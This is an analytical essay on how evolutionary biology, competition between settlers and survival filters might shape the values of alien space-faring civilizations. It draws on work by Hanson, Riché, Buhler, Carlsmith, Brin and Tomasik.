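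The cells of a human body live roughly as members of a clonal species would. They descend from one fertilised egg, most of them die without leaving descendants outside the body, and white blood cells die in large numbers fighting infections. Members of a clonal species might regard their own deaths similarly and find it strange that humans hesitate to sacrifice one person for five. They would then lack the conviction that each life has a claim of its own, which the benefit to others cannot simply outweigh.

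However, clone-mates with large brains would have different memories and skills despite their identical genes, and losing the only one who understood the irrigation system would be a disaster for the rest. Selection would therefore favor protecting individuals who know something rare, but not those who are easy to replace. Human identical twins also have r = 1, and they do not treat each other as replaceable. But they are weak evidence about a clonal species, because human emotions evolved in populations where twins were uncommon.

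The solidarity would also stop abruptly at the boundary of the clone. Members of different clones in the same species may be no more closely related than strangers, in which case kin selection would not favor help between them. If the whole species were a single clone, this boundary would disappear, but selection would then have no genetic differences to act on until new mutations arose.

Some real clonal animals live with members of other clones. In the ant *Pristomyrmex punctatus*, all young workers lay a few eggs without mating. Satow, Satoh and Hirota (2013), in *Colony Fusion in a Parthenogenetic Ant, Pristomyrmex punctatus*, report that some colonies consist of one clone, but in some populations most colonies contain several. They suggest that colonies merge when good wintering sites are scarce. If they are right, practical need can lead different clones to merge even though merging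 lowers relatedness within the colony, and an intelligent clonal species might learn to live with outsiders for similar reasons.

The main obstacle to a clonal technological species is that most animal lineages that give up sex seem to die out before long, probably too soon to evolve a large brain. Sex combines useful mutations from different parents and helps lineages keep up with parasites. A species could instead keep sex but produce its young in identical batches. The nine-banded armadillo, a mammal, normally gives birth to identical quadruplets, but biologists have found little sign that the quadruplets favour one another. High relatedness permits extreme altruism but does not guarantee it, because the animals also need opportunities to help and some way of recognising whom to help.

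### Solitary animals and animals with thousands of young

Octopuses solve problems, explore objects and handle them skillfully, although their last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago. Most live for only a year or two, largely alone. A female guards her eggs without eating and dies around the time they hatch, so her young never learn anything from her.

Selection on a solitary animal like the octopus favours caution, curiosity and control over its own den. It does not obviously favour loyalty, gratitude or shame, because these feelings manage relationships that the animal does not have. Darwin's argument that intelligent animals would develop a moral sense would not apply to it, since he assumed they already had strong social instincts. An intelligent octopus might regret missing a meal, but it would have no lasting attachment to companions that could conflict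 with its appetite. The mother, who fasts while guarding her eggs, sacrifices as much as any human parent but never knows her offspring. The species might still hold something like a principle of non-interference.

Today's octopuses could not build a technological civilisation, because their generations don't overlap and each has to start again from nothing. They also live under water, where they cannot use fire. According to a review in The Wrath-Bearing Tree (2016), Wilson thought that civilisation required life on land for this reason, and that dolphins and whales would therefore never develop one. A lineage descended from octopuses could evolve longer lives and overlapping generations. By then it would have lived socially for many generations, and might also have evolved the feelings that go with social life.

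The number of offspring a species produces could shape its values as much as its sociality does. In a stable population, an average of two offspring per pair survive to breed, so if a pair has 10,000 young, about 9,998 of them die first. A parent that became attached to each one would waste effort it could spend on producing more, so selection would work against attachment to the very young. Members of such a species might care a great deal about one another once they had survived childhood, but regard the young as expendable. Humans would find this very foreign, because they see infants as the clearest example of someone who should be protected.

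High mortality alone does not make a species callous towards its young. For most of human history, roughly half of all children died before adulthood, and parents still loved them. Callousness also depends on how much parents invest in each child. A human mother can have only a few children and needs years to raise each one, so indifference to any of them would tend to leave her with fewer surviving descendants. Callousness is therefore less likely in a technological species, because large brains take a lot of energy to grow and a long time to train, which pushes a species towards having fewer young and looking after them.

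### A morality that grew from killing the young

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) to illustrate points about the nature of morality. It is fiction, and useful only as a thought experiment. In its first part, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, a human crew meets crystalline aliens who love their children but eat almost all of them. The children can talk by that age, and they beg for their lives.

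In the story, the aliens' ancestors had hundreds of offspring at a time and began to farm when they were about as intelligent as chimpanzees. Each tribe raised its young in a shared pen but could not feed them all. Any parent gained by adding more of its own to the pen, but the tribe did better if it killed most of the young and fed the rest properly. Tribes therefore came to punish parents who hid a child or spared their own. The emotions behind this first norm later came to support friendship, honour and concern for the tribe, and the aliens' word for "good" literally means eating children. Advanced technology eventually allowed them to limit births to one child at a time, but they chose not to because they had come to value the killing itself.

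The story's biology is doubtful. A parent that could recognise its own young would do better to feed them separately, and a tribe that allowed this would waste less food on children who were going to die, so selection both within and between tribes would work against the shared pen. Hundreds of young with full-sized brains would also take an enormous amount of energy to produce. The aliens' lack of any idea of forgiveness is questionable too, since in Nowak's models, selection favours strategies that forgive occasional defections.

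The psychological point holds despite these objections, because it assumes only that selection can attach moral feelings to whatever practice kept a group together, and that those feelings can outlast the need for the practice. An ordinary human example of the second assumption is the taste for sugar, which remains strong where food is plentiful. If both assumptions hold for aliens, we could not infer what a species regards as sacred from knowing that it is cooperative, honest and peaceful. Yudkowsky's aliens have all three virtues among themselves, and they have had no wars since the scientific method triumphed.

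Culture might correct such a value once it had lost its use. Wilson argued that culture can never break entirely free of the genes, because practices that lead to self-destruction or celibacy undermine themselves. But this limit is loose. Many people now use contraception to have far fewer children than they could raise, against what selection would seem to favour, so an alien culture might likewise abandon an ancestral duty. Such reform is not guaranteed, however, and a wealthy species could keep a wasteful and cruel tradition for a very long time.

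### Birds

Social birds offer the nearest contrast to primates among living animals. Their last common ancestor with mammals lived more than 300 million years ago and was probably not very clever or very social. Crows, ravens and parrots evolved their intelligence separately, but like apes they have long childhoods, form lasting relationships and use tools. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs, and their young stay with their parents for many months while learning to make them well.

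Some birds also appear to help companions who can give little in return. Darwin cites a traveller's account of an old, completely blind pelican that was very fat, presumably because others had fed it, and a naturalist's report of crows feeding blind companions. These are anecdotes, and the grey parrots that passed tokens to a neighbour are better evidence of the same tendency. They suggest that helping others does not depend on primate ancestry.

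A civilisation descended from birds would probably differ from humans in its values about family. In most bird species both parents raise the young, whereas few male mammals do so. Either parent can keep an egg warm, and in most species neither produces milk, so such a civilisation might expect fathers and mothers to have the same duties. It might also have stricter ideas about fidelity to a partner and weaker ones about loyalty to siblings. Nazca boobies often lay two eggs, and if both hatch, the older chick pushes the younger out of the nest to die. The parents do not intervene, because the second egg is insurance against the failure of the first, and a second chick is a burden once the first is healthy. Boobies are devoted parents by most measures, so they are a more realistic warning than the baby-eating aliens.

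Of the lineages considered here, birds seem the most likely to reach technology by a different route. Adults of at least one species, the pied babbler, already teach their nestlings to associate a particular call with food. Birds' brains pack neurons very densely, so a small head is less of a handicap than it looks. But flight limits how heavy the head can grow, and wings are poorly suited to handling objects. A flightless descendant with a free pair of limbs might escape both limits, but no living bird is close to that.

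### Does technology require human-like social lives?

One objection to most of these cases is that such species would never build a spacecraft. Building one takes knowledge accumulated over generations and far more skills than one individual can master. If that requires teaching, trade and cooperation with non-relatives, the species that settle other stars would resemble humans more than a survey of the animal kingdom suggests. Wilson considered, but very much doubted, a strong version of this idea, in which only one route leads to a civilisation based on culture. That route might require communication by sight and sound, a body large enough for ten billion neurons, and a society organised like a mammal's, in which case all civilisations would be at least roughly human-like.

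The requirement for teaching, or at least for learning from others, is the most convincing part of the objection. No individual on any planet could work out metallurgy, calculus and rocketry in one lifetime. This rules out octopuses as they are now and any species whose generations never meet. Writing could in principle connect such generations, but it is hard to see why a solitary animal would invent it.

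Technology seems to require large-scale cooperation, but it is less clear that this must include cooperation with non-relatives. Humans, the only example we have, needed non-relatives because human families are small. Some leafcutter ant colonies contain several million workers, and a colony of that size with human-level brains could fill a very large number of specialised jobs without trusting outsiders. So could a large group of clones. Trade would still help colonies obtain materials they lacked, but a powerful colony could take them by force.

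Even where the objection succeeds, it narrows the range of likely social abilities more than the range of likely values. A species that has to teach its young must keep some of them alive, but it can kill or abandon the rest. One that has to trade must keep its promises to trading partners, but it can regard everyone else as food. Among humans, the Romans taught, traded across three continents and cooperated with strangers on a scale few societies had matched, yet they also kept millions of slaves and left unwanted infants outdoors to die.

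## What competition and expansion select for

The settlers an intelligent species sends to the stars will be unrepresentative of it. States, companies and individuals compete for power long before any launch, and the winners may value things that most of their species do not. Once settlers leave, they compete with one another for unclaimed stars. If this competition were severe enough, species with very different ancestors might end up sending similar settlers, and whether they descended from apes, termites or birds would matter little for uA.

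### Seven races before the first launch

Riché argues for such convergence in *The Convergent Path to the Stars*. The argument concerns the "shapers" of a space-faring civilization, the smallest group whose characteristics would give a forecaster 80% of the predictive power of studying the whole society. Riché suggests that humanity's shapers might be the ten people with the most influence over AI if a few people hold power, or the top 10,000 if power is more spread out. Seven competitions determine who the shapers are. In some, the winner takes nearly everything, while others only eliminate some of the competitors.

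| Competitors | What it takes to win | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of biochemistry | Producing space-faring civilizations soonest and most often | Carbon-based life in water |
| Planets | Staying habitable for billions of years, with some instability | Planets with land, oceans and plate tectonics |
| Species on one planet | Being the first to build a space-faring civilization | Social, land-living predators with large brains, which learn well from one another |
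| Regions | Early growth in population, industry and trade | Regions with coasts or rivers and plenty of energy |
| States | Far more economic and military power than other states | States that value science and economic freedom |
| Companies | Being early to sell digital products on a large scale | Large technology companies |
| Individuals | Influence over the first superintelligent AIs | People with great wealth, technical skill or political power |

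Competition between biochemistries could be very one-sided. Estimates of how often a given kind of life produces a space-faring civilization multiply many uncertain factors, and Riché takes the uncertainty to span 40 to 100 orders of magnitude. Suppose two kinds of life each have a rate that could lie anywhere in a range of 40 orders of magnitude, with each order equally likely. The chance that the two rates are within a factor of ten of each other is about 5%. One kind would almost certainly produce space-faring civilizations much more often, and earlier, and its descendants would take most of the room. Real rates would be closer together, because they share factors such as the number of planets.

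However, we can infer little about values from the outcome of this race. Whether a species' cells contain water or some other solvent has no obvious bearing on whether it is kind. The size of its planet is not much more informative. A small planet loses its atmosphere and the internal heat that moves its crust, while a very large one may have an opaque atmosphere and gravity too strong for big animals. But Earth, which has none of these problems, produced animals as different as termites, octopuses, Nazca boobies and humans.

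The races between states, companies and individuals bear more directly on values, but the only evidence about them comes from human history. Riché expects states that value science and economic freedom to win, and thinks that religious and welfarist cultures slow a country down. But the Soviet Union, which had very little economic freedom, put the first satellite and the first human into orbit. Riché expects the winning individuals to be wealthy, have a scientific outlook and live in a rich technology hub. This describes the people who run AI companies today, and some of these traits may be specific to California.

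### Convergence through culture and trade

Civilizations might also converge because they face similar problems. Nowak's five routes to cooperation can apply to habits that people copy as well as to genes. Riché also points to self-domestication, in which a group's norms affect who has children. If a group kills or drives out its most violent members, they leave fewer descendants, and after many generations the group is calmer and more willing to follow rules.

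Economic pressures would be much the same everywhere. Any society with large shared projects gains from norms that punish members who benefit without contributing. Anyone who delegates a task knows less about it than the person doing it, which makes honesty and a good reputation valuable. For reasons like these, Riché expects other civilizations to have some form of property rights, along with incentives for productivity and invention.

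These are good reasons to expect aliens to have contracts and a concept of cheating, but weaker reasons to expect mercy. Self-domestication selects for obedience to whatever norms a group enforces, such as the norm of eating children in Yudkowsky's story. Even in humans, it may have reduced only one kind of violence. The primatologist Richard Wrangham argues that humans became much less prone than chimpanzees to hot-tempered aggression but remained very capable of planned aggression, which they used to execute bullies in their groups.

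### The Civ-Similarity Hypothesis

Riché uses these arguments to support the Civ-Similarity Hypothesis, which holds that humanity's space-faring civilization would produce about the same expected value per unit of resources as other space-faring civilizations. In the formula for the value of human expansion, uA would then roughly equal uH. Because the hypothesis concerns expected values, individual civilizations could still differ a great deal, and Riché does not claim that aliens would share human morals.

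The hypothesis depends less on the races than on Riché's starting assumption that humanity is typical, which follows the principle of mediocrity. *Alien Counterfactuals* makes the same assumption and adds that evidence could in principle overturn it. Riché thinks humanity would have to be strongly abnormal before we should change the estimate much, because we know so little about how a civilization's origins affect what it eventually does with a galaxy.

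Riché acknowledges that the post leaves out the arguments against similarity. Perhaps the most serious is that competition selects for the ability to win, not for particular goals. An army can win territory whatever its leaders want to do with it. Winners will tend to be capable, ambitious and well organised, but two winners could be alike in every respect Riché lists and still want to use galaxies for different things.

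Concentrated power also makes a civilization's values harder to predict. Suppose the people who shape a civilization are like random draws from a population whose members differ in how much they care about strangers. Their average concern for strangers will vary between civilizations about a hundredth as much as it varies between individuals if 10,000 people shape each civilization, and about a third as much if ten do. Competition that leaves ten people in charge therefore makes civilizations differ more, unless it also selects for a particular attitude to strangers, and nobody has shown that it does.

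Small differences in values can also have large consequences. Two civilizations might agree about honesty, property and science but disagree about whether digital minds can suffer. If both run trillions of such minds, one could allow suffering throughout its galaxies that the other would forbid. We do not know which side aliens would take, so the mediocrity prior still holds, but it is much easier to overturn than Riché supposes. If one side creates a value of 1 per unit of resources and the other −1, evidence that raises the probability that aliens take the better side from 50% to 60% moves uA from 0 to 0.2.

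### Burning the cosmic commons

Settlers who have left home are much harder to govern. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models what would happen if they differed in their values, made their own decisions and kept whatever stars they reached first. In the model, a "seed" lands at an oasis, such as a star, builds up resources there and launches more seeds. If a colony launches N seeds and on average one in A survives the journey, the expected number of survivors is G = N/A.

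Suppose that N = 1,000 and A = 100, so that G = 10. A lineage with these values grows fast, but a rival could overtake it by leaving each star sooner with fewer seeds, or by flying faster and losing more of them. As long as G is above 1, a lineage can give up some offspring for speed without dying out. At the very front, selection leaves only the fastest strategy that keeps G at 1, so each colony has one successful offspring on average, however many seeds it launches. Hanson calculates that if a colony had to launch a trillion ordinary seeds for one to survive, it would do equally well with a million that were twice as tough. It would therefore put up to a million times as many resources into each tougher seed.

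Settlers at the front of an expansion could put few resources into anything that did not help them move. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008) describes them growing as fast as they can at each star and neglecting what happens there after their seeds have left. They could still find value and happiness, much as people living near subsistence have done. Hanson gave at least a 5% chance that this picture would apply well to at least 5% of humanity's descendants in a million years, so it is a baseline for comparison rather than a confident forecast.

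Most of the settled universe would lie far behind the front, where selection pressures differ. A lineage that occasionally left a few settlers behind would lose very little speed, so selection against doing so is weak. Hanson assumes that defending a star takes far fewer resources than invading one, so those who stayed could keep their stars. They would determine what happened in the region for a long time, and Hanson calls their strategies somewhat arbitrary, because the race to expand does little to favour one way of staying put over another. So even in the model that gives competition the most power, competition determines behaviour mainly in a thin moving shell, and nearly all the volume inside goes to whichever settlers the front-runners happened to leave there.

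The model also depends on there being many generations of settlers. *Space races* points out that Hanson's settlers travel short distances and so have many generations in which to evolve, whereas settlers who made very long journeys would have few. If, for example, one strategy yielded 1% more successful descendants per generation, its followers would gain about 5% on their rivals after five generations. After 10,000 generations, roughly the number of ten-light-year hops across the Milky Way, their numbers relative to their rivals would have grown by a factor of about 10^43, and the rivals would in effect have vanished. Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably travel a million light-years in one voyage. If settlers can make such voyages, selection has far fewer generations in which to change them.

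### The Grabby Values Selection Thesis

Buhler generalises Hanson's idea in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, which holds that some values favour expansion more than others, so, other things being equal, we should expect those values to be more common in the civilizations that expand most. This selection can happen between civilizations that compete for territory and between factions within one civilization. Buhler thinks competition within a civilization would matter much more, unless an early lock-in prevents it.

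Delay matters much less between distant civilizations than between factions that share a home planet. In a simple calculation that ignores the expansion of space, two civilizations start 500 million light-years apart and expand towards each other at nearly the speed of light. If one of them deliberates for 1,000 years before setting out, the border where they meet moves by about 500 light-years, a tiny fraction of the width of the Milky Way. But if one of two factions on the same planet waits 1,000 years, the other reaches every star 1,000 years before it, and the faction that waited gets only what its rival leaves behind.

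Buhler calls the thesis trivially true but is uncertain how strong the selection is. One reader commented that selection needs many diverse competitors and a long time, and that the people now trying to control advanced AI seem more acquisitive than average, but not drastically. Buhler replied that the relevant competition has hardly begun, because nobody is settling other star systems yet. Advanced AI might also make selection faster once it starts. Both could be right, since we can infer little from weak selection today about a race that lasts millions of years.

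### The price of caution

Buhler thinks that the winners of such a race may care little about suffering. Imagine two groups on one planet. Enthusiasts care only about creating good things, such as happy lives, while cautious settlers also care about not causing suffering. Suppose that expanding at full speed would cause three units of suffering for every ten units of good, and that the cautious settlers think one unit of suffering cancels one unit of good. The enthusiasts count a gain of ten and see no reason to slow down. The cautious settlers count a gain of seven and would gain more from a safer method, so they have a reason to stop and look for one. While they look, the enthusiasts claim other star systems. A third group that gave suffering four times as much weight as the cautious settlers do would expect a net loss of two and might never leave the planet.

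One reply is that the cautious settlers should expand first and pursue their values later, since territory is useful for almost any purpose. Buhler cites an argument by the researcher Carl Shulman that settlers who want to create rich, happy lives would expand nearly as fast as settlers who want only to expand. A probe that can build an industry from raw rock already carries a vast amount of information, and instructions to build something worthwhile at the end would add very little. If those instructions slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years.

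Settlers can put off creating happy minds until they have claimed their territory, but they cannot put off preventing harm that occurs on the way. They might need to run software that suffers, for example, or a cruel rival might seize their probes. Another commenter on *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* compared advanced technology to a mountain summit. If many paths lead to the top, people who refuse to cause suffering can take a harmless one, but if the only path requires suffering software, they will lose to those willing to run it.

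The stricter the cautious settlers are, the more they also lose. A probe has very little computing power compared with a settled galaxy. If the suffering in transit were a millionth of what was at stake later, settlers who weighed harms against benefits would go ahead at nearly full speed, and only those who refused to cause any suffering would stay behind. In that case, selection would act strongly against absolute prohibitions but only weakly against a concern for suffering that allows trade-offs.

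### Rivals who cannot be copied or bought off

The reply from patience is a case of the strategy-stealing assumption, a term the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. It holds that people with good values can copy whatever works for their rivals and differ only in how they finally use the resources. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), Carlsmith argues that the assumption may fail against "locust-like" agents, who want only to grow and consume. Such agents might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Settlers who wanted the galaxy for something else could not copy them without destroying it.

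They could not bargain with the locusts either. Two groups that want to use galaxies would both gain from an agreement not to burn them, but locusts would gain nothing from it. Carlsmith therefore distinguishes competition with locusts from ordinary arms races, which leave every participant worse off and which the participants could in principle agree to end.

The size of the locusts' advantage depends on physics. If ordinary engines can come close to the speed of light, burning a galaxy for extra speed gains almost nothing. Most galaxies are also out of reach, so the gain from burning resources shrinks as settlers claim the last reachable ones. Locusts would be far more dangerous if interstellar attack were easier than defence, because everyone else would then have to devote large amounts of resources to weapons for as long as the locusts survived.

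### Stopping the race from within

A civilization might avoid much of this by preventing its own settlers from competing. Hanson grants that if a strong and stable central government kept all settlers' personalities nearly the same, that shared personality would determine the pattern of settlement, even if it favored slow expansion. But the government would have to act while the home system is still growing quickly and can send richer and more advanced forces after anyone who breaks away. Once growth slows and a varied enough group of settlers is far enough ahead, the home system can no longer influence them.

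In a 1998 email exchange with the computer engineer Wei Dai, Hanson estimated that the resources needed to catch such settlers would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Dai thought that nearby colonists could police them. Hanson objected that the colonists in each policed region would still fear falling behind their neighbours, and Dai replied that this might affect only the borders and leave the interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that this would last very long, but said that it would take a model to find out.

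Machines could preserve their instructions far more reliably than animals preserve their genes. Suppose a probe stores three copies of its instructions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given point. A majority vote corrects any single error, so an error can survive only if two or more copies are wrong at the same point, and the chance of that is about three in a trillion. Copying errors, on which natural selection depends, would become extremely rare. However, this protects only the wording, and settlers who keep learning might come to interpret the same words differently.

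Carlsmith worries that strict control could lead to totalitarian rule or end discovery and growth, but still thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of it, at least against locust-like values. Such control also would not restrain locusts from elsewhere. According to the border calculation, a united civilization could spend thousands of years planning and lose very little territory to distant rivals, but only if it could defend what it held when they arrived.

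### Speed and endurance without conquest

Over cosmic distances, selection clearly favours civilizations that expand at close to the highest possible speed and last for billions of years, because they will occupy far more space than others unless the others are vastly more numerous. But unlike the civilizations in Hanson and colleagues' model, they need not visibly alter their territory or stop others from arising there.

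When two fast-expanding, durable civilizations meet, they must stop or fight if each tries to keep the other out, but both can keep expanding if each can live among the other's settlements. Selection might therefore favour civilizations that prepare for coexistence from the start. These civilizations would have reasons to leave most stars and planets intact, because a dismantled region has little to offer a partner, and large engineering works could attract rivals or suggest that their builders want a monopoly. Many motives for expansion, such as curiosity or early warning of threats, also do not require rebuilding galaxies.

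These arguments and the counterarguments are equally speculative. Rapid expansion might require the energy of whole stars, although small probes might manage with fuel from planets. A civilization that admits others gains nothing from neighbours who exclude it, and if defence is as easy as Hanson assumes, they can exclude it indefinitely. Coexistence would then be an advantage only where enough others practised it, as with tit-for-tat in Nowak's model. If quiet civilizations became common, the replacement share would be lower than their territory suggests, because they would occupy many galaxies but use few of the resources there.

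### Narrow means, open ends

Selection could narrow the range of attitudes that affect expansion. Hanson's essay *The Great Filter* argues that settlers who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to reproduce become outnumbered. Successful settlers would probably also plan far ahead, accept the loss of many probes, and keep agreements with partners who could retaliate. After very long competition, they might value growth for its own sake, because those who valued it only as a means could sometimes decide they had enough and stop.

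Selection has much less influence over what settlers eventually do with their territory. Patient settlers with different terminal values behave alike until there is nothing left to claim, so competition for territory does not favor those who will fill galaxies with happy minds over those who will fill them with monuments. Selection also has little effect on how secure settlers treat creatures that can neither help nor threaten them, so a civilization that wins by being patient and trustworthy could then treat such creatures generously or cruelly.

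Similarity between civilizations may not be good news, because competition strong enough to make aliens resemble humanity's descendants would also change humanity's descendants. If both then created only a tenth of the value that a humane civilization would, uH and uA would both equal 0.1. At a replacement share of 0.84, human expansion would be worth 0.016R, compared with 0.16R when both equal 1. Weak competition leaves more room for a humane civilization to survive, but also for ancestry, culture and chance differences in who holds power to make aliens very different from humanity's descendants.

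## Whether long-lived technological civilizations must be peaceful

Some writers on SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, expect a harsher kind of selection before any settlers leave home. A species that can build starships can also build weapons capable of destroying it, and these writers think that aggressive species will use them on themselves. The astronomer Carl Sagan gave the best-known version in *Cosmos* (1980), where he thought it pointless to worry about an advanced civilization's intentions because its long survival probably meant that its members had "learned to live with themselves and others". An alien in his novel *Contact* claims that aggressive civilizations destroy themselves "almost always" (the quotation site Quotewise reproduces both passages). Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), excerpted on the web page *fermi paradox*, describes a "time of perils" that some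 civilizations survive by setting limits on what anyone may do.

Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) make a more cautious version of this argument in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* They suggest that uncooperative civilizations may tend to die out early, so a civilization old enough to explore the galaxy may have outgrown its aggression. If they are right, uA should be higher than we would estimate from a survey of evolved species, because many of the worst civilizations would have died out.

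The argument has four premises:

- Every species that reaches the stars first goes through a period in which its own technology could destroy it.
- Aggressive species are much more likely than peaceful ones to destroy themselves during that period.
- The period is long enough, or dangerous enough, to remove most of the aggressive species.
- Whatever stops the survivors from killing one another also makes them kind to outsiders.

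Human history fits the premise about timing, since people built nuclear weapons 12 years before they launched a satellite. The other premises are more doubtful.

### How much a constant risk removes

If a civilization has the same probability, r, of destroying itself every year, its chance of surviving for t years is (1 − r)^t. At a risk of 0.1% a year, about 37% of civilizations survive for 1,000 years, but only about one in 22,000 survives for 10,000. At 0.001% a year, about 90% survive for 10,000 years.

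*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models the danger from microbes and similar threats that an individual could possess. With one set of inputs, one civilization in 10^24 is still communicating after 56,000 years, and one in 10^42 after 100,000 years. A constant risk of just under 0.1% a year gives roughly the same fractions.

A filter this severe would leave the universe almost empty. Two disenchanted SETI pioneers, Iosif Shklovskii and Sebastian von Hoerner, used it to explain the absence of alien signals, and *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) points out that humanity would then probably destroy itself too. The replacement share would be close to zero, and the values of the few survivors would hardly matter. The filter would leave many civilizations, nearly all of them peaceful, only if it killed the aggressive ones and spared most of the others.

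As an invented example, suppose half of all civilizations are peaceful, with a yearly risk of 0.01%, and half are aggressive, with a yearly risk of 0.1%.

| Length of the dangerous period | Peaceful civilizations that survive | Aggressive civilizations that survive | Peaceful share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 98% | 82% | 54% |
| 1,000 years | 90% | 37% | 71% |
| 10,000 years | 37% | 0.005% | 99.99% |

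If the danger lasts for 10,000 years, Sagan's conclusion follows almost automatically. But if settling space ends the danger after 200 years, a tenfold difference in risk barely changes the mix of survivors. A dangerous period of T years multiplies the odds that a survivor is peaceful by about e^((ra − rp)T), where ra and rp are the yearly risks that aggressive and peaceful civilizations face. Over 200 years, this factor is only 1.2.

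A short period could still eliminate most aggressive civilizations if they faced a much higher risk. At 1% a year, only 13% of them would survive for 200 years, and 88% of all surviving civilizations would be peaceful. Humanity's record does not rule out a risk that high, because a civilization facing it would have a 44% chance of lasting as long as humanity has since 1945.

Settling space might not end the danger, however. *Space settlement and the time of perils* compares distant settlements to Bolivia and Bhutan, which do not fight because they hardly interact. But it adds that pernicious ideologies and misaligned AI could spread between settlements at the speed of light, and quotes Ord's view that the risks of war and tyranny are correlated across planets. Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018) concludes that the probability of human annihilation could rise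 in a colonized universe. On that view, the filter would keep operating after civilizations settle space, but less thoroughly, because a war among thousands of star systems would rarely kill everyone, and the survivors might well be those who struck first.

Even on one planet, aggression does not always destroy the aggressor. If one state developed nuclear weapons well before its rivals, it could conquer them and have nobody left to fight. Its civilization would then pass through the filter with the conqueror's values. Riché expects war and environmental damage to remove some of the civilizations that cooperate badly, but he thinks such filters are probably much weaker than the races between species, states and companies. One of his more speculative filters works against peaceful societies, because without pressure from conflict their cultures might drift away from whatever keeps them productive.

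### Ways to keep the peace

*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper on whether advanced civilizations might be dormant, suggests that the civilizations that survive powerful technologies are mostly *coordinated* ones. This is easier to defend than Sagan's claim, because a civilization can be coordinated without being kind.

Simon Knutsson and Brian Tomasik, two researchers concerned with reducing suffering, discussed what would happen if humanity nearly died out and recovered, or if another species on Earth took its place. Tomasik reports the exchange in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* Knutsson pointed out that to colonize space, the successors would have to cooperate instead of fighting endlessly, which suggests that they would be more moral or peaceful than we were. Tomasik replied that they might curb infighting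 through authoritarian rule, or through strong group loyalty that did not extend to outsiders. They might then be less compassionate than people are today.

Tomasik's reply applies equally to aliens. A species could have a low risk of self-destruction because its members care about one another, because the police read every message, because a dictator controls all the weapons, or because everyone is devoted to a single nation. These societies would look the same in the survival model, since it contains only r.

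Compassion may even be the least reliable protection against some dangers. Suppose one person could kill everyone with an engineered microbe. If all but one in a million people were too kind to do it, a population of ten billion would still include 10,000 who might. Surveillance or strict control of the equipment could stop them. The biotechnology model is therefore a reason to expect surviving civilizations to watch their members closely, but not a particular reason to expect them to be gentle.

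Tomasik cites a further argument for Knutsson's side. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that "extractive" institutions, through which a small group exploits everyone else, produce growth only in economies far behind the technological frontier. If so, dictatorships would tend not to be the first to colonize space. Tomasik accepts that technological progress may require peaceful conditions, but he considers technology more inevitable than democracy because conflict forces states to develop it, and he cites present-day China as an advanced non-democracy. A dictator could also seize technology that a free society had invented.

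In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) argues that humans are probably more empathetic than the average civilization, for two reasons. Humans seem much more empathetic than the average animal, partly because of parental care and trade, and people will generally agree with their own society's morals more than with those of a random other society. He concedes that any technological civilization might share some of the causes of human empathy. This weakens his first reason considerably, because the average animal could not build a technological civilization. His second reason shows that we would probably prefer human values, not that humans are more empathetic.

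### Two kinds of aggression

Wrangham's account of how humans became less hot-tempered suggests how a species could be calm within its own communities and still be dangerous to outsiders. He argues that humans lost much of their reactive aggression (angry responses to threats or insults, such as bar fights) but kept their proactive aggression (planned attacks in pursuit of a goal, such as ambushes). Proactive attackers tend to choose victims they can overpower at little risk to themselves.

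In 2006, Wrangham and two colleagues estimated that chimpanzees physically attack members of their own communities at least a hundred times as often as people in small-scale societies do. Yet the two species had similar death rates from violence between groups. The data were limited, but they fit Wrangham's account.

Technology capable of destroying a planet would be most dangerous in the hands of a species prone to reactive aggression. Its leaders might launch missiles in a rage, or misread an accident as an insult. Species that planned their aggression carefully would be less likely to attack a rival who could destroy them in return, so fewer of them would destroy themselves. Some still would, because a state might plan a surprise attack that it wrongly expected to win. But a species could survive for a very long time by being patient and cautious and attacking only those who could not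 retaliate, which would probably include most of the species its settlers met.

### Assumed altruism

David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, has criticised SETI supporters for assuming that advanced aliens will be altruistic. He thinks they confuse reciprocity and sacrifice for relatives, which are common in nature, with pure altruism, the rare kind of help given with no hope of reward. He therefore suspects that the ideal of universal altruism reflects the liberal Western culture of those who expect to find it in space. The science writer Keith Cooper cites Brin in Centauri Dreams' *SETI and Altruism* (2020) and calls the hope that aliens will broadcast an encyclopedia of their knowledge a fantasy based on an outdated belief in their selflessness.

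Brin's best example is the stranded whale. When people hear of one today, many rush to the beach to save it, but for most of history people would have rushed there to eat it. Brin attributes the change to knowledge about whales and, above all, to full stomachs. This partly supports the optimists, since a civilization that can cross interstellar space is presumably well fed and well informed. But he thinks the change also required a culture eager to include outsiders, and that many human cultures regard this eagerness as excessive. He imagines that intelligent bears, whose males often kill cubs, might come to regard the habit as a sin or write great literature about its beauty.

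*Too Damned Quiet?* (2011) considers the claim that any species advanced enough for interstellar travel would have learned to respect other cultures. It finds little support for this in the last few thousand years of human history, and notes that everything alive has presumably evolved to compete for resources. It leaves open whether enlightened self-interest might restrain aliens anyway. Brin expects aliens to understand fair trade even if they don't understand altruism, but fair trade would protect only those with something to offer.

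### Peace through collective defence

The most recent defence of the peaceful side relies on self-interest instead of altruism. Borisenko (2026), in *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, argues that a planet loses control of its colonies almost as soon as it founds them. The colonists' descendants evolve to be better at expansion than the people who stayed behind, and the home planet could not win a war against them, so its safety depends on cooperation. Neighbouring civilizations that cooperate can also defend one another against a lone aggressor. Cooperators therefore outlast aggressors, and hostile civilizations become rare. Borisenko adds that conquest would not be worthwhile, because moving anything between stars takes so many resources.

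This gives civilizations a reason not to attack their allies but much less reason to spare outsiders, and aggressors could form an alliance too. The claim about conquest also assumes that attackers want to carry resources home, whereas settlers seeking territory would use the resources where they found them.

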